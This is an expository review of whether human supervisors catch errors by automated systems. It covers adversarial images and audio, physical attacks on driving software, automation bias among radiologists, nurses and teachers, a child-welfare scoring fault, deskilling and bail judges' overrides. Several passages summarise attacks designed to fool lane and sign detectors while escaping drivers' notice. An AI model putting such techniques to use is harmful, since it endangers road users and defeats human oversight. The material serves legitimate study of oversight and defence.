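The models that Redgrave and Czajka trained to resist altered images correctly identified 28% to 51% of the weakly altered birds, but no more than 8% of the strongly altered ones. An attacker who wants to fool such a model reliably therefore has to use changes that a person may notice. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that resistance to weak alterations matters most, especially where a human operator could spot the strong ones. This seems a sensible way to divide the work between person and machine, but the resistant models correctly identified only 35% to 63% of the clean photographs, so whoever supervised them would have many more ordinary errors to catch.

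### When people make the machine's mistake

A reviewer is most useful when her mistakes differ from the model's. Adversarial inputs seem ideal for human review because the model goes badly wrong on pictures that seem obvious to a person. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether people still classify such pictures correctly when they have almost no time to look, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*.

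In one experiment, 38 people saw each image for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by random patterns that cut off further viewing, and then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. Some images carried an alteration designed to push computer models towards the wrong label. Others carried the same alteration flipped upside down, which degraded the picture about as much but no longer matched its contents. People made more mistakes with the matched alteration than with the flipped one. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables but less clear for spiders and snakes.

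In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong labels. They might see an aeroplane, altered to look like a dog to a machine, and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the label that matched the alteration more often than chance would predict, so the alterations did more than blur the image.

Elsayed and colleagues say that the altered images generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. Their evidence for this is weaker, consisting mainly of the pictures themselves, which readers can inspect, and an email survey of 13 participants. The alterations were also far stronger than they needed to be to fool a model, and participants could see them on the screen. The findings suggest that a reviewer who only glances at each case will share more of the model's errors than one who looks carefully, so hurrying reviewers makes them a less independent check. They do not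 show that drivers will misread altered road signs, which drivers usually see for much longer than a fifteenth of a second.

People may also have some sense of how a machine goes wrong. In 2019 Zhou and Firestone showed people images that had fooled image-recognition programs and asked them to guess which label the machine had given. They picked the machine's wrong label more often than chance. This matters for inputs that look odd but harmless, because people need to know how the machine will interpret them to see the danger. People seem somewhat able to predict this, at least when they are told that a machine is involved and given a choice of answers, but a driver passing a battered cone is not asked to make that guess.

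Whether people appear to understand a manipulated input can depend as much on the test as on the input. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) reports experiments on garbled recordings that speech-recognition software accepts as commands. Earlier researchers had asked listeners to write down what they heard and, because none could recover the words, concluded that 0% had understood. Lepori and Firestone made new recordings by the same method and asked easier questions, with 100 people recruited online for each of five experiments. When listeners heard a recording both forwards and backwards, they picked out the version that contained speech 70.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They chose the missing last word of a familiar phrase 67.6% of the time and the answer to a spoken sum 64.6% of the time.

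In the experiment closest to an override, people heard a single clip and had to say whether it contained speech, much as a phone owner might wonder about a burst of noise from a nearby speaker. They were right 62.2% of the time. They identified 63% of the speech clips and wrongly accepted 38.5% of the reversed ones, which gives a d′ of only about 0.6. They also knew that roughly half of the clips contained speech, which a phone owner would not know. People can therefore perceive more than the earlier figure of zero suggested, but not reliably enough to protect their phones.

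### What drivers say they would do

Flagging an image in a questionnaire differs from deciding to take over a car. Several groups that designed attacks on driving systems have asked about something closer to the takeover decision.

One group designed a road patch, covered in what looks like dirt, that makes a lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane. They recruited 100 people with driving experience through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to imagine that such a system was steering. The participants saw still pictures of the road at points from three seconds to one second before the car would have left its lane, and said for each picture whether they would take over. The participants believed the survey was about road surfaces.

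The most visible version had dense white markings, but fewer than 20% of participants would have taken over at two and a half seconds or earlier, and fewer than 25% at one second, just before the car began to veer. With the two fainter versions, the early takeover rates were below 15%, similar to those for a patch with no markings. The researchers conclude that most drivers don't think of a dirty patch as something the system can't handle. As with the battered cone, people could see the dirt but had no reason to connect it with the steering, even though 79% of them had used a lane-centring system.

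Drivers could learn to make that connection, but real roads have many patches and stains, and drivers who took over at every one would reject many correct outputs.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes pictures that resemble street art or advertising but that sign-recognition software mistakes for real traffic signs. The pictures worked 97% of the time in tests on two commercial vehicles. When 121 people were asked whether a picture contained a real sign, 21% said yes, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life.

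Most people correctly saw that the picture was not a sign, and most also found it a little out of place, but neither observation is a reason to take the wheel. A further test with 100 people helps to explain why drivers and the car's software interpreted the picture differently. People recognised a stop sign mainly by the word on it, while the software relied more on its shape and colour. Ma and colleagues did not ask whether anyone would take over. In the road tests, however, the false sign appeared on the car's dashboard or central screen, so a driver who saw nothing wrong with the picture could still have caught the mistake there.

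*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026) is the most realistic of these studies, because participants watched moving video and did not know what to look for. The attack uses sunlight and shadow to put bright stripes on the road, which lane-detection software misidentifies as painted lines. Sixty licensed drivers, told they were evaluating driving in different weather, watched recorded drives and pressed the space bar whenever something seemed abnormal. They missed the stripes in 80% of cases in clear weather and 85% on a wet road.

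Participants raised alerts in 20% of the altered drives and 14% of the normal clear-weather drives, which had no stripes. This gives a d′ of about 0.2, meaning they could barely tell the two apart, although the comparison is rough because alerts in the altered drives counted only while the stripes were present. An automatic check that tracked the lane from one video frame to the next did much better, preventing between 58.5% and 68% of the false lanes.

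People do react when something looks obviously wrong. In the study that altered a cruise-control system's camera images, 30 people sat in the driver's seat of a parked car and watched recorded drives on its monitor. With the two faintest alterations, nobody watching the video said they would take over, and fewer than 20% said so when they saw enlarged still images. More than 75% noticed a cruder, random pattern. When shown a picture of a conspicuous physical patch from an earlier study, 80% said they would take over.

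This 80% is far higher than the 25% or less for the dirty road patch, even though the boldest dirt was also easy to see. The reason may be that a strange printed pattern looks like an attack, while dirt looks ordinary. But the two studies asked different people different questions. Those who saw the printed pattern had also just watched a series of altered videos and answered questions about whether anything was abnormal, which would make most people suspicious.

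### How far to trust these figures

The results depend heavily on whether participants knew what to look for. The students and the people judging bird photographs knew that many of the images were altered, so their results are closer to an upper limit on what people notice than to what they would notice at work. The drivers watching for "anything abnormal" are a better guide to ordinary supervision, though even they had been told to watch and given a key to press.

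It is harder to tell whether the driving studies overstate or understate how often drivers would take over. Participants could say they would take over without facing any consequences, which should inflate the rates, but still pictures leave out movement that might catch a driver's eye. Participants also never saw the car do anything wrong. The dirty-patch pictures stopped just before the car would have veered, and in the shadow videos the simulator's own driving function steered, so the stripes didn't affect the car. These studies therefore measure whether people are suspicious of an input. A driver who ignored the stripes might still react when the car began to drift, if there was time.

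The samples are small. With 60 drivers, a detection rate of 20% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If none of 30 people take over, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. Most of the drivers in the shadow study were men under 28, and half had never used an automated vehicle.

A more serious problem is that the people who ran the driving studies had designed the attacks and wanted them to look inconspicuous. The dirty-patch survey accepted only people who would not take over on an unaltered road, which screened out careless answers but also the most cautious drivers. The shadow study excluded anyone who had worked out its purpose, which some may have done by noticing the stripes. Both choices are defensible, but they would tend to raise the share of people who missed the attack. Liu and colleagues tested other people's attacks and found most of them conspicuous,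 although their inspectors were looking for alterations.

Researchers sometimes have to screen online participants. Liu and colleagues first tried to recruit through Mechanical Turk and received almost random answers to 200 questionnaires. About half of the answers were "different", whether the two pictures shown were identical or completely different. They recruited students instead. If a Mechanical Turk survey without screening found a low detection rate, the reason could be that participants weren't paying attention to the survey.

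Some security researchers simulate the human driver with a rule. In the main tests of the cruise-control attack, the simulated driver intervened if the alteration changed the picture by more than 15% on average. With automatic emergency braking switched off, the attack caused a collision in 82.6% of runs. The result was the same for every threshold above 1.5%. With a threshold of 1%, the attack succeeded in 20.4% of runs, and at 0.5% it never succeeded. The protection from the simulated driver therefore ranged from almost none to complete, depending on the threshold the researchers had to assume.

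## Whether professionals notice wrong recommendations

The drivers in those studies had to guess from how the road looked that the software was about to fail. Radiologists and teachers using a decision aid can see its conclusion on the screen, usually beside the evidence, and nothing happens until they decide. They also know the subject and rarely have to answer within seconds. If people with these advantages still accept wrong recommendations, slow reactions can't be the reason.

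Researchers usually test whether professionals notice wrong recommendations by giving them cases with recommendations attached, some deliberately wrong, and comparing their final decisions. Ideally, they measure how often people are right with a correct recommendation, with a wrong one, and with none. Many studies leave out the cases with no recommendation, which makes it hard to judge how much harm the wrong recommendations did, because people who erred might have erred anyway.

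### Wrong suggestions on scans

The best-known experiment has no such baseline. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports on 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps determine the patient's follow-up care. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

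The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a 2023 release by the Radiological Society of North America. The last column is calculated from the two before it, using 28 correct suggestions and 12 wrong ones.

| | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced readers | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
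| 11 moderately experienced readers | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| 5 very experienced readers | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Accepting every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Only the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, did better than they would have by accepting every suggestion, and only by about one point. All three groups rejected nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions, and the less experienced readers lost more by doing so than they gained by correcting wrong ones. The table somewhat understates how often readers objected, because a reader could reject a wrong category and then choose another wrong one. The suggestions were also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

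In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the images showed lung cancer. The radiologists had no advice in the first session. In the other three, each image was labelled "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly by an AI program. A researcher had actually chosen the labels, marking four cancers as normal and eight healthy lungs as abnormal. The analysis covers five readers, because the sixth didn't fully believe the cover story.

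Without advice, the readers missed those four cancers 2.7% of the time. With the wrong label, they missed them between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time, depending on how the researchers presented the results. For the eight healthy patients, they asked for a needless CT scan 51.4% of the time without advice and at least 80.5% of the time with the wrong label. These eight images evidently looked suspicious even without the label. Readers did better with correct labels than with no advice. The figures are rough because five people reading four cancers make only 20 readings per session, but the rise in missed cancers is too large to attribute to chance.

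Both experiments used invented advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) instead used a commercial program and its real mistakes. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 brain scans, once with the program's marks and once without. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark.

Three of the readers were trainees with a year or less of experience reading brain scans. They rated the falsely marked spots as certainly clear 63.3% of the time without the program and 23.3% of the time with it. For three board-certified radiologists, the rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, a drop small enough to be chance. For three specialists in brain imaging, the rate was 63.3% both with and without the program.

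The program also helped the three trainees find all of the real aneurysms, up from 69% unaided. Together, they found 11 more aneurysms and recommended 12 more unnecessary MRI scans. Many doctors would accept that trade-off, but it would be worse in ordinary practice, where only about 2% of people have an aneurysm and the program's false marks would outnumber its correct ones.

Some readers may follow a mark they don't believe. Two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up the program's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. In Bernstein's experiment, readers asked for needless scans slightly more often when they thought the AI's result would stay in the patient's file (86.0%) than when they thought it would be deleted (80.5%). In the five-step account of an override, readers who follow a mark they doubt fail at the fourth step, the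 decision to object.

### Errors that leave no mark

A false mark gives the reader a place to look, but when the program misses a cancer, nothing on the screen suggests an error. Skitka's students missed far more events when their aid gave no alert, and radiologists seem to do the same. Bernstein and colleagues cite earlier work by Alberdi and others on cancers that a mammography program had failed to mark. Readers without the program identified the cancer in 46% of readings, compared with 21% for readers who had it.

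*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a similar result from an eye-tracking study. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The size of the drop is uncertain because the sample is small and the researchers had included a high proportion of AI errors in the test. But the two studies agree on the direction, and both include a comparison without advice, which the Dratsch experiment lacks.

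One possible cause is that many of Kim's readers assumed the makers of commercial software had tuned it to miss as little as possible, and they worried little about aneurysms it might have left unmarked. That assumption is reasonable, but a reader who holds it will treat an unmarked scan as partly checked already. To catch a missed aneurysm, the reader would have to search the whole scan without relying on the software, which would use up the time the software saves. Reading time in that study fell by about a quarter with the software, from 179 seconds per scan to 136.

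### Nurses and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, ran a much larger experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. In some conditions they also saw a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, notes highlighting the relevant data, or both. The predictions ranged from accurate to badly misleading.

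The three researchers scored participants by how well their concern separated patients who were heading for an emergency from those who were not. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they report that participants did 53% to 67% better than they did alone when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A 100% drop means that participants were no more concerned about the emergencies than about the other patients, and a larger drop means that they were more concerned about the other patients.

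Participants easily handled some cases on their own that the algorithm struggled with, but they got those cases wrong when they saw its misleading predictions. Follow-up analyses suggested that they couldn't reliably tell which predictions were right. The researchers don't think the participants were being lazy or knowingly leaving the decision to the algorithm.

The vital signs that contradicted a bad prediction stayed in view. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the highlighted data.

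These results don't show that nurses would be better off without the tool. If a good prediction improves performance by about 60% and a bad one worsens it by about 108%, the midpoints of the two ranges, then the tool lowers average performance only if more than about a third of its predictions are badly misleading. The researchers object to such averages because they can hide rare disasters, and a missed emergency is worse than an unnecessary visit to a bedside. In addition, most of the participants were undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced ward staff would respond.

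### Harsh marks and generous ones

None of these experiments shows whether people defer to machines in particular or to advice in general. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, already marked 5 out of 10, and was randomly told that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI grader. The mark was always wrong, because the student had either four of five answers correct, which deserved an 8, or only one, which deserved a 2. A list beside the work showed which answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. They then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far these were from the fair one.

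| | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | Average distance from the fair mark, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Mark too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When a mark was too harsh, teachers who thought an AI had given it stayed further from the fair mark. The raw difference is 0.2 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and where they worked, Goulas and colleagues report a difference of 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the AI label made no significant difference, but that estimate is so imprecise that an effect of 0.3 points falls within its margin of error. Still, the label's effect did depend on the direction of the error in a test that combined both groups, so the 22% applies only to harsh marks.

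The label also matters less than the error that remained under either label. The preset mark was three points off, and the teachers' own marks were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, even though they had the answer key. No group graded the work without a preset mark, so some of this error may reflect how these teachers normally grade. For example, some might never give a 2 to a student who had tried.

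Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect on harsh marks mainly to teachers seeing the AI as competent. This explanation is weak because they asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and they report that teachers rated the AI as less competent than a colleague whether the mark was harsh or generous. The effect was larger among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain.

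Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Much of what people call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. A hospital can still expect more deference to a machine than to a colleague, since a colleague doesn't comment on every scan.

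Wrong recommendations can mislead physicians even when they know that AI makes mistakes. In a trial that Sánchez also reviews, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI could consult a chatbot's suggestions on six written cases. For a randomly chosen half, the suggestions contained serious errors in three of the cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the rest. Because all 44 had taken the training, the trial can't show whether it gave them partial protection.

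### A fault at a child-welfare hotline

The best evidence that professionals resist wrong recommendations comes from an accident involving a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county gave the hotline's staff, known as call screeners, a program that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children involved. The screeners decided whether to send someone to investigate. The program labeled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to turn one down.

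The county later discovered that the program had calculated some scores incorrectly from incomplete histories, because database queries had returned zeros in place of data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the screeners saw and did on 11,802 calls, some from before the county used the program. Most of the displayed scores were correct or close to it.

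Screeners did well when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Cases that deserved the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The results of the investigations supported these decisions. In the 11 to 15 range, more than half of the families with underestimated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

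Screeners did less well when the score was too high. They sent 57% of the cases that carried a mandatory label by mistake for investigation, compared with 66% of all cases with that label, a fairly small difference. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from turning cases down. At lower scores, there was no clear sign that they corrected overestimates.

The screeners could correct errors because they had information that did not come through the program. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, where the history that the program had read as zeros was still intact. They also had time to look, and all those hired before the program arrived had learned to judge such records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the program gave only a number, with no account of the data behind it. A summary of that data might have exposed the fault,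 or it might have persuaded the screeners that they didn't need to open the records.

The study doesn't show how screeners would have handled the same calls without the program, but the period before August 2016, when they worked without it, gives some idea. Before that date, screeners investigated 58% of the cases that would have deserved the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, so they were not simply ignoring the program. But it isn't certain that they recognized the wrong scores as wrong. Screeners who decided mainly from the call and the records, and gave the score only a little weight, would produce much the same figures. A "wrong" score here is one that differed from what the model should have produced, and even the intended score could misjudge a family.

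The screeners seem to have worked around the fault for months without identifying it. It made little difference to the children whether the screeners had spotted an error or just relied on better evidence, but the distinction matters more to anyone who hopes that staff will report a broken system.

### Losing the skill to disagree

De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether screeners hired after the program arrived would have done as well. Bainbridge raised the same concern about plant operators who never learned to run the process by hand. Medicine now has some direct evidence on this question, almost all from colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Programs can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works.

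Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors who use such a program become worse at finding adenomas without it. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before the program was introduced and in the three months after. Sánchez reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The true drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

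The study was not randomised. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop. The mix of patients whom doctors examined without the program may have changed once it was available for others. Seasonal changes could also have affected the results, because the study compared only the three months before the program was introduced with the three months after.

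The most substantial evidence so far comes from a Norwegian trial. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
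|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The program helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the trial's margin of error rules out a fall as steep as the Polish study's central estimate, but not a smaller one. The two studies also measured different outcomes, so the Norwegian figures would not show a decline in a doctor who had begun to overlook only the smallest growths.

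Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish drop may therefore reflect a habit of relying on the AI's marks that fades once doctors stop using it. If so, the doctors' skills would recover in the long run, but patients could still be worse off if their doctor has the program only on some days and sees them on a day without it.

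Training with AI might even help doctors find more adenomas without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with a detection program and three who had trained without one. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer to inspect the bowel, perhaps because they had learned from frequent alerts to look closely. With only three doctors in each group, though, the difference in detection could be due to the individual doctors rather than their training.

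The evidence that AI erodes skill is thin and mixed. These studies all measured what doctors find when the program is off, but to override a program that has missed something, a doctor has to find it while the program is running. Her unaided skill is only a rough upper limit on how well she will do that.

### What separates caught errors from missed ones

The hotline screeners and the nurses both had evidence that could contradict the machine. The nurses saw the prediction in the middle of a display of patient data, while the screeners had a telephone call that was not part of the model's input. Having a separate source of information seems to protect people better than looking again at the same source. Forming an opinion before seeing the suggestion probably helps too. Kim's readers were told to look at the program's marks first, which may have made the trainees easier to sway.

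Expertise in the exact task helps. False marks swayed trainees but not the specialists in brain imaging, although there were only three specialists. General seniority helps less. The Greek teachers had taught for 20 years on average, and the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with their experience. The most experienced mammogram readers in Dratsch's study still failed to give the right category in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Some experts make the opposite mistake and give good advice too little weight, which can do as much harm.

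None of these experiments varied the time people had, so its effect is harder to judge. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on decision aids. The hotline screeners had time to open the records, but they also had a reason to, because they could learn so little from a number alone.

Larger errors were easier to catch at the hotline, where a score 12 points too low did little to stop screeners from investigating, but the nursing participants did worst when the prediction was most wrong. This may be because screeners who had heard an alarming call had clear evidence to weigh against a low score. Nursing participants who let the prediction shape how they read the vital signs would have had no independent evidence to check it against, so a larger error would have misled them more.

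Some failures, even large ones, can be seen only across many cases. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals had installed before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who dismissed a false alert was right to do so, but she saw one patient at a time and could not have known how often the program missed sepsis in others.

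## When people reject outputs that were right

The mammogram readers in Dratsch's experiment followed wrong suggestions, and they also rejected nearly a fifth of the right ones. Mistaken rejections are easy to overlook because someone who objects looks careful, and often nobody finds out what would have happened if she had accepted the output.

### Algorithm aversion

Some people reject advice from a program that they would accept from a person, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when this is the wrong choice. In 2019, however, Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Later results have been mixed.

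The same person can show both algorithm aversion and automation bias, because they cause errors in different cases. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sorts cases by the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer. A person can abandon a right answer because of bad advice or keep a wrong answer despite good advice, and someone who can't tell good advice from bad is likely to do both.

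In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found both mistakes in the same people. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online recruitment site to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by crediting the student's effort. An AI model labelled each example, and the researchers arranged for 80% of its labels to be right. The table covers the version in which participants saw the label without an explanation. Its d′ and c columns use the earlier formulas for sensitivity and criterion.

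| | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels rejected | d′ | c | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | 34.0% | 20.6% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 70.3% |
| Non-tutors | 24.5% | 13.4% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 74.2% |
| Accepting every label | 0% | 0% | – | – | 80% |

The two groups were about equally poor at telling wrong labels from right ones. The tutors objected more readily, and because four labels in five were right, their extra objections did more harm than good. They would have broken even, with as many mistaken rejections as errors stopped, at a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, but their actual rate was more than twice that.

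The tutors also followed bad advice. On the examples that the AI got wrong, they were wrong 51.6% of the time without a label and 66.0% with one. But they were hardly experts. Their average age was 22, and without labels they did no better than the non-tutors. Their confidence in their training may explain their objections better than expertise does.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also use good advice badly without disliking it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each one, they estimated the probability of various abnormalities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Alongside the X-ray, they were shown an AI model's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers scored the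 radiologists against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions shrank the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI's prediction was that nothing was wrong, with high confidence, and fell when its prediction was uncertain. Access to clinical history, which was not part of the AI's input, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

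To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists combined the two sources:

log odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds without the AI)

An ideal reader would set both b, the weight on the AI's evidence, and d, the weight on her own, to 1, and would count the AI's evidence only for what it added to hers. The radiologists' estimated b was 0.26 and their d was 0.87, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. In the best-fitting model, they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

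An example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose 10% of patients have a lung condition, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is three times as common in patients with the condition, so the odds rise to 3 to 9, or 25%. The AI then gives a raised score, which is also three times as common in patients with the condition. If the score is based only on that shadow, it adds no new evidence and her estimate should stay at 25%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she triples the odds again to 9 to 9, or 50%.

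The typical radiologist in the experiment behaved as though a missed abnormality were about twice as bad as a false alarm, which means recommending follow-up when the probability of an abnormality exceeds one in three. Counting the shadow twice would therefore lead this radiologist to reverse a correct decision not to recommend follow-up.

If she also gives the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26, the factor of three shrinks to 3^0.26, or about 1.33, and she ends up at 31%. (This keeps her own evidence at full weight, for simplicity.)

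| | Correct probability | Treats the AI as independent, full weight | Treats the AI as independent, weight 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI reacted to the same shadow | 25% | 50% | 31% |
| The AI found separate evidence | 50% | 50% | 31% |

If she makes both mistakes, she changes her assessment too much when the AI's score adds no new information and too little when it does. She can even change it in the wrong direction. When an X-ray looks suspicious, a middling score may be higher than the average patient's but lower than she should expect for that X-ray. The score should then make her less worried, but it makes her more worried.

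Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make its advice harmful, because the radiologist's judgment still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. The advice can do harm when radiologists ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own. In about a fifth of the readings, the radiologist's apparent reasoning and the correct reasoning pointed in opposite directions, and the AI's predictions made those readings less accurate.

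These findings don't prove algorithm aversion in the strict sense, since the radiologists might have discounted a colleague's opinion just as heavily. The findings are also consistent with the earlier experiments in which false labels misled radiologists, because a radiologist can give advice too little weight on average and still let it change her decision in a close case.

### Scoring a judge's overrides

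Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if a judge had released him, but Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way to estimate it in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city, where a program scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention before trial. The judges could override the program for any reason, and they rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

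The judges' legal task was to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, defined as a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. A judge might override the program because she ranks defendants differently or because she prefers to hold more people. To isolate differences in ranking, the researchers compared each judge with the program at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the program had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

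The judges had held some of those low-scoring defendants, so there was no record of how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges roughly at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across judges and extended the line to a 100% release rate to estimate how all the defendants below that score would have behaved.

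On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the program (standard error about 6 points). An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, though this figure is less certain (standard error 14 points). On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released went on to commit misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. By a rough calculation, only about 9% of the people they held would have offended or missed court. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the misconduct rate among those released, but raised the number of incidents from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants.

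The more successful judges overrode the program about as often as the others and used the information it had in much the same way, but they seem to have made better use of information it lacked. The less successful judges put more weight on a missing telephone number or an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and less on warning signs that officers had noted in the file. They also set cash bail more often, while the more successful judges more often required supervision or treatment.

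The less successful judges also overreacted to vivid events. After police arrested another defendant, who was on release, for a serious violent crime, these judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the successful judges' rate barely changed. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the researchers could not measure each judge's skill precisely and had to sort judges by probable skill.

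Judges had little opportunity to get information the program lacked. They generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and typically asked the defendant nothing. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, by contrast, had heard the call and could open the original records.

The judges also accepted some of the program's recommendations. Their release rate dropped by nearly 14 points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommending leniency made bail judges 30% to 40% more likely to be lenient in marginal cases.

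### People and machines against the better of the two

The radiologists and the judges fit a broader pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports differences between these conditions as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap in average performance divided by the spread among participants.

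On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person (g = −0.54), but it beat both when the person was better (g = 0.46).

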